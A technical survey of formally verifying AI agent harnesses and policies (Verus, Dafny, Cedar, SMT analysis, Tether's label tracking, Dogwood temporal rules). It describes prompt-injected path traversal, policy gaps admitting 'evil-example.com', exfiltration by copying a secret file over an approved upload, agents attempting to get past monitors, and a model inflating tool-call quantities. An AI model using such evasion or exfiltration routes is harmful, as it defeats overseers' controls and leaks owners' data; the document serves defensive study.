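The precondition on `open_and_read` requires Verus to prove the safety property, `inside_work(path@)`, at the point of the call. The model's output doesn't help prove this. Verus can use only the fact that `allowed` returned true, which the postcondition of `allowed` makes equivalent to `inside_work(path@)`. If a programmer deletes the `allowed` check, Verus rejects the program.

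Suppose the model requests `/work/notes.txt`. The parser produces the parts "work" and "notes.txt", `allowed` finishes with a depth of 2 and "work" as the first name, and the harness reads the file. Now suppose an instruction planted in the notes leads the model to request `/work/../etc/passwd`. The parts are "work", `Up`, "etc" and "passwd". The depth rises to 1, falls to 0 and then rises to 2. When it rises from 0 the second time, the code compares the new first name, "etc", with "work" and records false. `allowed` returns false, so the harness opens nothing and `one_round` returns `None`, which the surrounding loop can report to the model as a refusal. The model can request another path in every later round, and the same proof covers each request.

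The proof doesn't cover the parser, but a parsing mistake cannot get a forbidden path past the check. The parser always produces an `Action`, and the same `path` value goes to both the check and the read. A garbled request might make the agent read the wrong file inside `/work`, but not one outside it. This would no longer hold if the harness checked the parsed path and then opened the model's original text. The proof also assumes that `read_from_disk` opens the file that the path's parts describe, but a symbolic link can make it open a different one.

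Ordinary Rust code can safely call `one_round` because it has no precondition. `open_and_read` has a precondition that unverified callers could ignore, so the programmer can keep the function private or mark it `unsafe`, which forces outside callers to declare that they are bypassing the check. Verus's `-V check-safe-api` option checks whether a library is safe for any unverified caller that doesn't use unsafe code.

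### From one round to every run

Some rules, such as a cap on the number of steps, depend on earlier rounds, unlike the rule that a path must lie inside `/work`. A real harness also has histories and branches that policy writers would rather leave out. Moon and Varshney's theorem handles both complications.

They describe the harness as a system that moves between states. In a state s, the model emits a typed action a, and the harness responds with a boundary event e and moves to a new state s′. The event is what reaches the outside world, such as a file read. The harness must respond to every action, so a refusal is also a step, with an event that has no effect. A policy is a statement Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of a single step. For `read_file`, Π is true unless e reads a path outside `/work`. A policy can also cap the number of steps, because s′ contains the updated count.

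The method needs two such systems. The abstract system M contains only what the policy needs, and the concrete system I describes the harness in more detail. One relation pairs states of M with states of I, and another pairs their events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. The two starting states are paired.
2. Whenever two states are paired and I takes a step on an action a, M can take a step on the same action that leads to a paired state and emits a paired event.
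3. Whenever a step of M satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

The theorem assumes this refinement and that every step of every run of M satisfies M's policy, whatever actions arrive. It follows that every step of every run of I satisfies I's policy, whatever model chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of I, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. By the first condition, the run's starting state is paired with M's. By the second, M can match the step on a₀ with its own step on a₀, which leaves the two systems in paired states again. The same argument applies to every later action, so M has a run with exactly the same actions. By assumption, every step of that run satisfies M's policy, so by the third condition the result also holds for I.

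The argument treats the model only as the source of the actions, so the model can be any function from the history so far to an action. If the model samples its output at random, the same argument applies to each fixed set of random choices.

I is still a mathematical description, so Moon and Varshney add a corollary for deployed systems. It also assumes that every externally visible effect of the running software corresponds to some event of I. The theorem does not establish this assumption, and a harness with a second, unmodelled route to the disk would violate it.

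Assuming nothing about the model also limits what we can prove. We cannot prove that an agent will finish its task, because the model may never choose the right action. We also cannot prove that the model will stop asking for tools, so the harness has to guarantee that the loop ends, for example by capping the number of steps.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal Python framework that represents an agent's workflow as a graph. The harness moves from one node to the next along the edge that matches the current action. The two systems, the policy and the proofs are all in Dafny, not Rust, and Dafny's compiler turns the verified dispatch loop into Python. The model is an external method, `GetActionFromLLM`, which, like `ask_model` above, has a return type but no postcondition.

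The action type has four variants, and the policy allows the agent to read only paths under a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a set number of steps. To pair the states of the two systems, the proof needed an invariant with further facts about the concrete system, such as that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter.

An AI pipeline wrote the specifications and proofs for two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny checked each path through the dispatch loop in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney believe their work is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They also tested the compiled Python with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

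The rule about reading looks weaker than its description. The final lemma expresses it as `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this compares characters, as the name suggests, a root of `/work` admits `/workshop/plan.txt`, and a root of `/work/` still admits `/work/../etc/passwd`. Unless other code resolves the path first, an agent could read a system file without violating any theorem, because the proof shows only that every allowed action satisfies the policy as written.

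PocketFlow also depends on a small piece of trusted code that supplies the typed actions while the program runs. In safe Rust, the compiler ensures that a value of type `Action` is one of the listed variants. Declared types are not enforced at run time in Python, so the trusted code must ensure this itself.

### How much a shell command takes away

Such a theorem gives a strong guarantee when the action type is narrow, such as a short list of typed actions. Suppose somebody adds a variant `Shell(String)` to the `Action` type in the Rust example, and the harness runs whatever command it contains. Verus can still prove that `open_and_read` receives only paths inside `/work`, but the theorem doesn't cover the files that a shell command reads, which are limited only by the shell's own restrictions. Moon and Varshney accept this consequence.

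The harness could inspect each command before running it, but Franco and Gershenson show that no inspection can be exact. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same results as some known dangerous program. To block every such program and nothing else, a filter would have to decide whether any given program behaves like the known one, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A finite blacklist fails because there are infinitely many ways to write a program with the same behaviour. A list of approved programs fails once it includes an interpreter, such as Python's, because the dangerous program can then be passed to the interpreter as input.

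Despite the paper's title, these results still allow proofs about harnesses. They rule out a filter that blocks every harmful request and accepts every harmless one, but a permission check is allowed to refuse harmless requests. A rule that permits only the exact commands `ls` and `date` is easy to verify, though it also turns the shell back into a short list of typed actions.

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes free-form code and shell commands as the most flexible way for an agent to act, and the appropriate one while a method is still evolving. However, somebody must independently verify every program the agent generates.

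A harness can keep much of this flexibility by applying the narrow type to a program's effects instead of its text. In AWS's Rex, for example, the Rust functions that scripts must call to reach files or the network could serve as the typed actions in a containment proof. The proof would cover any script, because a rule about which files a script opens doesn't depend on what else the script computes.

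*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that guaranteeing enforcement requires a policy in a formal language and, typically, a well-defined vocabulary of actions, such as system calls or the endpoints of a web service. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes building that vocabulary into a type. Each skill, an add-on for an agent, comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it may use. The function that carries out requests accepts only requests for listed capabilities, and the type checker rejects any code that might pass it a different request. Because requests arrive at run time, the code has to test each one first, much as `one_round` tests a path before calling `open_and_read`. The proposal is for a JavaScript runtime, not a Rust one.

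### Actions and content

Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to what they call boundary-enforceable properties, which can be stated in terms of the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the harness. An example is "The agent sends email only to addresses on this list." The theorem doesn't apply to "The agent's emails are truthful", because that depends on what the text means and on facts the harness doesn't have. They say the method covers unauthorised network traffic, irreversible payments, destructive file operations and tampering with monitoring, but not truthfulness, deception or manipulation.

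A harness can still enforce some properties of text. It can provably refuse any message that exceeds 500 characters or contains a stored password letter for letter. The same checks can't rule out a message that hints at the password or encodes it in a way nobody anticipated.

In the Rust example, content leaves through `Finish(String)`. The proof puts no condition on that string, which goes to a person who may act on it. An agent with a fully verified `read_file` could therefore still give a false summary of the notes, or persuade the user to paste in a private key. Franco and Gershenson compare the person to an interpreter, with the chatbot passing along a harmful program as text, though they offer this only as a very abstract analogy.

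### Does a stronger model weaken the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney say their guarantee rests on a property of deterministic code that "does not weaken with model capability". This is correct for the theorem. A more capable model chooses its actions more cleverly, but it still chooses from the same type, and the proof covers every sequence of those actions. Methods that act on the model itself lack this advantage. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

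A stronger AI model is still more likely to find existing gaps that the theorem doesn't cover. Kumar distinguished specification gaps, between what people want and what the formal specification requires, from modelling gaps, between the formal model and the real system.

Moon and Varshney's example of a modelling gap is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an attacker gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. A model that could find and exploit such a flaw might cause effects that never pass through the harness. The narrow action type helps too, since an agent that can only name a path and return text has far fewer ways to attack a kernel than one that can run its own programs. Moon and Varshney recommend combining containment proofs with sandboxing, which can limit the damage from bugs beneath the harness.

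Specification gaps are harder to contain in this way because the model can exploit them using only permitted actions, as in the Cowork upload. A stronger model could find longer combinations of permitted steps that add up to harm. Franco and Gershenson find that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group, so separate proofs for two harnesses would not cover one agent acting on files that the other wrote.

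Moon and Varshney reply that a gap between the specification and the running code leaves an audit trail, and that engineers can repair the gap however capable the model is. This makes such a gap easier to find and fix than a fault hidden in a model's training. The audit trail helps less when the policy permitted every step, because the log then contains no violation to investigate.

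## What can be proved about a single decision to allow or refuse?

The check in `read_file` had its rule built into the code, so changing the rule meant changing the program and proving it again. A company with many agents and tools would rather keep its rules in separate files, which an auditor can read and a policy engine can apply. The engine may then apply the rules wrongly, or the rules may permit something nobody wanted, and ruling out each fault takes a different kind of proof. Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's Rex, has both kinds. AWS wrote the production engine in Rust, but the proofs about the engine are for a Lean model of it.

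### Cedar's decision rule

A Cedar request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds further facts such as the arguments of a tool call. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, defines when a set of policies C allows a request ρ, given a store σ of data about users and resources. In slightly simplified notation:

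```
allow(C, ρ, σ)  ⇔   (some permit c in C has eval(c, ρ, σ) = true)
                 ∧  (no forbid c in C has eval(c, ρ, σ) = true)
```

A request therefore needs at least one matching permit, and a single matching forbid outweighs any number of permits.

Suppose an agent called `helper` has a tool, `fetch`, that makes web requests, and its owner writes two policies:

```
// Policy A: the agent may use our own sites
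permit (
  principal == Agent::"helper",
  action == Action::"fetch",
  resource
) when { context.host like "*example.com" };

// Policy B: nobody may send data out
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"fetch",
  resource
) when { context.method == "POST" };
```

The star in Policy A stands for any run of characters. Four requests from `helper` come out as follows:

| Host | Method | Policy A | Policy B | Decision |
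|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com | GET | true | false | allow |
| docs.example.com | POST | true | true | refuse |
| pastebin.com | GET | false | false | refuse |
| docs.example.com | missing | true | error | allow |

The last row shows the dangerous case. Policy B refers to a value that the request doesn't contain, which is an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that ends in an error. Policy B is a prohibition, so a tool that sends data whenever the method is missing will send it despite the policy.

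Cedar has a validator that catches such errors in advance. It checks policies against a schema, which lists the possible actions and the data that each request must or may contain. If the schema makes the method optional, the typing rules in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reject Policy B unless it first tests whether a method is present. But with that test added, the condition `context has method && context.method == "POST"` is false when the method is missing, and the request still goes through. To block it, the policy's author has to forbid every fetch that doesn't specify the method GET. The validator guarantees that a policy that passes won't fail with a type error, but it doesn't check whether a request with a missing value should be allowed.

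### Seven theorems about a model

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote Cedar's evaluator, authorizer and validator a second time in Lean, as short functions that people can read and a computer can run. They proved seven properties of this model:

- Cedar refuses a request if any forbid policy applies to it.
- Cedar refuses a request if no permit policy applies to it.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy applied to it. (This is the previous property turned round.)
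- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference to the decision.
- To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request, and this gives the same decision as evaluating them all.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error.
- Every Cedar function finishes.

The proof of the forbid rule takes a few lines. The model's authorizer lists the forbid policies and the permit policies that apply, and it allows the request only if the list of forbids is empty and the list of permits is not. If any forbid policy applies, the list of forbids is not empty, so the authorizer refuses the request. The proof doesn't depend on what the policies contain, so it holds for every possible set of policies.

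The validator took far more work to prove correct. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the validator's proof took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, compared with 347 lines for the evaluator and authorizer together. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while attempting the proof. One would have made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which are so rare that random testing had missed the bug.

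### From the model to the Rust engine

None of the seven theorems is about Rust code. AWS checks the model against the production engine by differential testing. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, and both versions compute an answer. If the answers differ, at least one version is wrong.

The generator matters as much as the number of tests. If it generated policies and data independently, most policies would refer to users and attributes that don't exist, and the tests would exercise little except error handling. Cedar's generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests about that data. Even so, Disselkoen and colleagues found that 35.5% of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false". A generator they added later reduced this to 9.7%.

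The Cedar model was originally written in Dafny. Shah reports in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that small changes to the program, or minor updates to Dafny or its solver, made proofs time out. Moving to Lean cut the time to check all the proofs from 519 seconds to 185. Testing sped up even more. The Dafny model, compiled to Java, took at least about 3,300 microseconds per test request, while the Lean model takes 4 or 5, so the same testing time covers several hundred times as many cases.

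By early 2024, testing had found 21 bugs and proof attempts had found 4, though Shah counts 25 from testing. Only 10 of the 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The rest came from checking the Rust code against general properties, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. In one mismatch, the Rust code accepted IPv4 addresses with octal numbers and the model did not. Programs that handle octal differently read 010.0.0.1 as different machines, which matters for any rule that lists addresses. In another, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid IPv6 address.

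Testing also missed bugs, and Disselkoen and colleagues list nine. In one, the Rust evaluator implemented the `in` operation incorrectly, and the test generator never produced an input that exposed the error. Cedar uses `in` to test whether a user belongs to a group, so an error there can affect any rule about a group, such as administrators or interns.

AWS now runs far more tests. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million a night and says that no version ships until the two sides agree. If 100 million independent random tests produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million of the generator's inputs would cause one. This is strong evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about attackers, who choose their inputs instead of drawing them from the generator.

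There appears to be no published deductive proof about Cedar's Rust engine itself. Kani found the string-search panic by checking part of the Rust code directly, though only up to a bound. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues considered Verus, Aeneas, Kani, Prusti and Creusot and decided against all of them. The tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library, and the team would have had to rewrite its code into less natural forms for each release. They also decided against writing the product in Lean and shipping the C code that Lean generates, because few developers know Lean and failures would be hard to debug.

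The case against direct verification has weakened since then. Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of SymCrypt, more than three times the 4,877 lines in Cedar's evaluator and authorizer. The comparison is rough, because cryptographic code mostly does arithmetic on fixed-size arrays, while a policy evaluator works on trees, sets and strings. Amazon has also directly verified a different authorization engine. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes this engine, AuthV2, which took four years and went into production in early 2024. It behaves the same as the engine it replaced and runs three times as fast. AuthV2 is not a Rust program, so it gives no direct evidence about how hard the same job would be for Cedar.

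### Asking a solver about the rules

Policy A contains a mistake, and even a perfect engine would enforce the policy as written. Suppose the owner meant the agent to reach only two hosts, docs.example.com and api.example.com. The engine theorems hold for every set of policies, so they can't show that this set is wrong. To find the mistake, we need to check whether these particular rules allow any possible request from this agent to a host outside the list.

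Cedar's symbolic compiler turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Write p for the principal, a for the action, h for the host and m for the method, and assume the schema requires every request to supply a host and a method. The two policies become:

```
A  =  (p = helper) ∧ (a = fetch) ∧ (h ends with "example.com")
B  =  (a = fetch) ∧ (m = "POST")
```

By the decision rule, Cedar allows a request exactly when A is true and B is false. The question adds that the host is not on the list:

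```
A ∧ ¬B ∧ (h ≠ "docs.example.com") ∧ (h ≠ "api.example.com")
```

One solution is:

```
p = helper    a = fetch    h = "evil-example.com"    m = "GET"
```

In this counterexample, the policies allow a request that the owner didn't want to allow. Anyone could register that domain. The mistake is similar to the `/workshop` bug, except that the loose comparison is at the end of the text instead of the beginning.

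The owner might try `like "*.example.com"`. The solver would then return something like "old.example.com", which belongs to the company but isn't on the list, and somebody has to decide whether the rule or the list is wrong. If the rule instead names the two hosts exactly, the formula contains

```
(h = "docs.example.com" ∨ h = "api.example.com")
  ∧ (h ≠ "docs.example.com") ∧ (h ≠ "api.example.com")
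```

Each of the two alternatives contradicts one of the inequalities, so the formula has no solution. The "unsat" result applies to host names of any length.

Solvers often fail to settle statements about "every i", as Verus users find. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar to avoid this problem. The language has no general loops, and its translation into logic produces only formulas without "for every", of a kind that a correct procedure can always decide. On their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

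The translation can have bugs too, so Torlak wrote it in Lean and proved it correct against Cedar's formal semantics. A solver may return impossible data. In Torlak's example, an online school permits users to take introductory computer science courses, and the query checks whether this policy denies everything. The solver's raw answer includes a course category that is its own ancestor. SymCert adds conditions to rule out the loops that matter to the query, then repairs any that remain. It returns a sensible counterexample in which a user, Alice, takes a level-100 course, "Lean 101", in the computer science category.

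Torlak verified five analyses from an AWS service this way in one working day, and a demonstration tool built on them found possible mistakes in 3 of 8 sample applications. The results still assume that the solver is correct and that the service's production code matches the Lean version, which AWS again checks by testing. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* goes too far in promising that results will exactly match how policies behave in production, because the proof connects the formulas to the Lean semantics, and only testing connects those semantics to the Rust engine.

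The same technique can compare two sets of policies. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which people may view a photo if they own it, or if it is a public image file. A developer splits this rule into two permits, one for owners and one for image files, and adds a rule forbidding access to private photos. With O for "owns it", I for "is an image file" and P for "is private", the old and new versions are:

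```
old:  O ∨ (I ∧ ¬P)
new:  (O ∨ I) ∧ ¬P
```

The two versions differ when O and P are both true. Owners can no longer see their own private photos, and the tool reports the new version as "less permissive". Attaching the exception for private photos to the image rule alone makes the two versions equivalent. A test suite would catch this only if someone had written a test for an owner viewing their own private photo.

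### Policy checks at the agent's gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway between an agent and its remote tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, attaching a policy engine to the gateway blocks every call by default, and Cedar then decides each call from its arguments and the caller's identity. The gateway also works out which tools the policies would always refuse and hides them from the agent. This keeps the model from planning to use those tools, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the gateway would refuse the calls anyway.

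A solver checks policies when somebody attaches them. One of AWS's examples is a refund rule that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". No request can meet that condition, so the rule never permits anything. Another rule allows bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order. In a third example, one policy allows gold customers refunds under $100 and another forbids them refunds under $500, so the permit never takes effect. If the analysis finds such a problem, the gateway rejects the change and returns an explanation.

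These checks look for rules that are probably mistakes whatever the owner wanted. AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, also looks for ways to reach resources outside an agent's approved access. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that before accepting a proposed rule, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight can deploy the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to an open-source sandbox.

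NVIDIA has a similar tool for OpenShell, its open-source runtime for agents. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, each agent runs in a sandbox whose supervisor checks outbound requests and can allow a read but block a write through the same web service. A separate policy prover examines the permissions themselves, including any that come from connected services. It either proves that they stay within a boundary set by the operator or gives a specific action that goes beyond it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents the method as a way to review permission changes for long-running agents. Such an agent may ask for more access many times, and a reviewer who sees only the latest request can miss what it would allow when combined with the permissions already in place.

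Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test of such reviews, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository over twelve sessions of up to two hours each. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and nobody wrote to the repository. The result supports having a mechanical check after the reviewer, but it is weak evidence for the prover in particular, since an ordinary check of the policy's format might also have stopped the malformed proposal.

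ShoreGuard's *Policy Prover*, a third-party tool for OpenShell sandboxes, offers four ready-made questions, including whether an agent can send data to a destination off the approved list and whether it can write files despite a read-only root folder. When the solver finds a violation, the tool displays a table with the program, destination, port or file path involved. A query that exceeds its time limit, five seconds by default, proves nothing. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a comparable framework, also built on Z3, for rules in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an AI agent writing a policy may fit it to the existing tests and get everything else wrong.

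These results are all about policies. They don't depend on whether the program enforcing the rules is written in Rust, and they don't show that the program enforces the rules correctly.

### Wrong rules and misleading requests

A policy proof checks the rules against a specification that people also wrote, such as the list of approved hosts. If both miss the same danger, as the list in the Cowork attack did, the proof still succeeds.

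Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, said the scariest failures are silent ones, where a gap in the policy authorises an agent to do something its designers never intended, and that formal verification eliminates this risk (Computer Weekly, *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*). His colleague Shawn Bice was more careful when presenting Greenlight, cautioning that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled (Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). Organisations that deploy agents with OpenShell must also write the rules themselves (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia is touting a software tool to contain runaway AI*, 2026). AgentCore can draft Cedar policies from a plain-language description, but a person still has to judge whether the draft means what they intended.

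The request can be misleading as well. Cedar decides based on the host named in the call to `fetch`. If docs.example.com redirects to another site and the tool follows the redirect, the agent reaches a host that Cedar never considered. Checking the network connections themselves, as OpenShell's supervisor does, would catch the second request. Tools can also do more than their names suggest. AgentCore builds its schema from the tools' own descriptions, so a tool described as looking up an order that also marks it as refunded would pass any rule that allows looking up orders.

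Some parts of a request deserve more trust than others. One of AWS's sample policies gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its tool call. It can write 50 even if the customer ordered fewer. Cedar will correctly allow the call, and the tool determines whether the customer is then charged for 50 items.

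## What can be proved about data flow and limits over many actions?

Cedar decides each request using only the policies, the stored data and the request itself, so a repeated request gets the same answer. An agent can therefore do harm through a series of requests that each pass. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose list of servers, `data/servers.csv`, must stay on the machine. The agent may read the list for local checks, and it may upload a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to GitHub. Suppose it uploads the report, copies the server list over the report, and uploads the report again. Every step is within its permissions, and the two uploads are the same command, but the second sends the server list to GitHub.

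No rule about one request can tell the two uploads apart. The check needs some memory of what happened in between.

### Labels that follow the data

An information-flow label is a mark that follows data wherever a program copies it. Labels are ordered, and a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a. In Tether's sample policy, secrecy runs Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret. Each label also records trust, with Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, so a full label is a pair such as (Secret, Trusted).

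When data from two places mixes, the result gets the join of the two labels, written a ⊔ b. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For pairs, each part joins separately:

```
(Secret, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Secret, Untrusted)
```

If an agent pastes a password into text from a stranger's web page, the resulting text is both secret and untrusted.

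Tether keeps a label σ(f) for the contents of each file f, and a label T for the model's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. Slightly simplified, its update rules are:

| Action | What changes |
|---|---|
| Read f into the model's context | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write from the context to f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| Combine f and h into g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ σ(h) |
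| Upload f | Nothing |

Copying a file doesn't change T because the contents go from disk to disk without passing through the model. An agent can therefore back up a secret file and still upload an unrelated public one.

In the example, the server list starts as Sensitive and every other file as Public. One rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public:

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
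|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the server list over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

The agent might try to hide the list by copying it through several temporary files, f₀ to f₁, f₁ to f₂ and so on. Each copy gives the new file a label at least as restrictive as the old one's. By induction, the last file is still labelled at least Sensitive, so the same rule stops the upload after any number of copies.

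### Inferring what a shell command did

Applying these rules requires knowing that a command copied f to g, but an agent with a shell sends only text, and no one can reliably predict the command's effects by inspecting that text. Tether instead runs the command and observes it. A component called Isolate starts the command on top of a disposable layer over the file system, which keeps its changes separate from the real files. Isolate also records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the monitor decides whether to allow it. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

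Isolate then turns the system calls into actions. When a program writes to a file, the action counts as a write if the program has read no other file, a copy if it has read one, and a combination if it has read several. If the program prints to the screen, Isolate treats every file the program has read as having entered the model's context.

Isolate can't track what a program does with data between reading and writing, so it treats a script that reads `a.txt` and then writes unrelated text to `b.txt` as copying one to the other. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. Running `grep -r` on the whole disk, for example, opens every file, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secret ones.

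### The theorems about Tether

Tether's policies and monitor are written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold whatever labels a policy uses:

- Adding a permissive rule to a policy cannot override a rule that refuses an action.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass the second.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

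A policy's author can also describe a bad state and ask whether any sequence of permitted actions reaches it. A language model tries to prove that none does or to find a counterexample, and Lean checks the result.

One such theorem, for the policy used in the tests, is that Secret data never enters the model's context. The part about labels has a short proof by induction. Assume that T ⊑ Sensitive at the start. Only reading from disk and receiving a network response change T. Both replace T with T ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ is the label of the incoming data, and the policy refuses both unless ℓ ⊑ Sensitive. Since T and ℓ are each at most Sensitive, so is their join, and T ⊑ Sensitive holds after any number of actions. The full theorem also covers the data itself, tracked independently of the labels, and states that Secret data never reaches the context.

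Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for this 24-rule policy, including that Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.

None of these theorems is about Rust code. The prototype runs the policies directly in Lean. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster version, which they haven't built, could use a compiled runtime in a language such as Rust, with differential testing against the Lean version, as AWS does for Cedar.

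The theorems also take as given the list of actions that Isolate produces. If Isolate misses a copy, the monitor will give a file too low a label and may allow its upload. Isolate is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the operating system, the tracing tool and the proxy. Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate by generating random chains of file operations, carrying each out through randomly chosen shell commands and system calls, and comparing the monitor's result with the correct one. They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had gaps such as not tracking hard links (extra names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, none of its attempts succeeded.

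### How Tether did on recorded attacks

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In some runs an agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The evaluation compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands. Auto mode was tested both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

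| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 | 23 of 1,372 |

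Tether has a clear advantage on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and raised a third as many false alarms. Auto mode didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either configuration, because their behaviour isn't visible on the command line.

Tether's perfect score leaves out runs that Sistla and colleagues couldn't replay, runs that used background processes or databases, and attacks visible only in the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit. Among the excluded runs that they could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena would need a model to inspect the content. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and database connections could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but would also stop agents that need them for legitimate work.

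The false-alarm rate, 4.7% over both benchmarks, may also be lower than it would be in real use, because the team refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs after a language model drafted it. Most of the false alarms, 50 of 74, came from unrequested edits to protected system files, which an owner might want to know about. Even so, if one run in a thousand were an attack, a monitor with this rate would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it caught.

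Monitors of this kind cannot catch some leaks. Showing that a secret has no influence on what an outsider sees requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret, and a monitor observes only the current run.

### Rules about earlier events

A monitor can instead keep a log of past actions and let rules refer to it. AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for this purpose in August 2026. A Dogwood rule for deleting files could look like this:

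```
permit (principal, action == Action::"DeleteFile", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveDeletion"::response {
    input.path: context.input.path,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

One temporal policy permits a deletion only if an approval tool has approved the same path within the past hour. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists operators for conditions that have held since some event, for counts and for running totals. Ordinary Cedar policies remain valid.

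When an agent makes several calls at once, a limit can fail if the rule counts responses instead of requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, where an agent starts three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished. If the rule adds up responses, the total is zero each time and all three go through. If it adds up requests, including the current one, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and Dogwood refuses the last transfer.

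An event log is a poor way to follow data. A rule can refuse an upload if the agent earlier copied the server list to the uploaded file, but if the agent copies the list to a temporary file first, the rule has to include both copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m kinds of action that copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three kinds of copying, chains of up to four copies need 120 patterns, and none of them catches a chain of five. A broader rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the list, but it would also block harmless reports.

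Less can be proved about Dogwood policies than about Cedar policies, because solvers can't analyse Dogwood's temporal conditions in the same way. This is partly why AWS built a separate language. AWS also doesn't claim in its documentation to have proved that the temporal conditions are evaluated correctly. The open-source release in August was a reference interpreter that AWS intended for exploring and testing, not for authorising production traffic. For production use, Bedrock AgentCore supports Dogwood policies as a hosted service, and AWS has since released a local engine and a sandbox, Strands Box, that use the language.

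In the hosted service, a condition can cover at most the past 24 hours of one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. A cap of five refunds per session therefore doesn't limit how many refunds an agent can make in a day, unless something else limits how many sessions it can open.

### Limits that an agent can use up

Some permissions should run out as they are used. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) consider an agent that must send the public fields of a private report to Alice exactly once. Untrusted text may contain instructions to send the whole report, use another address or send twice.

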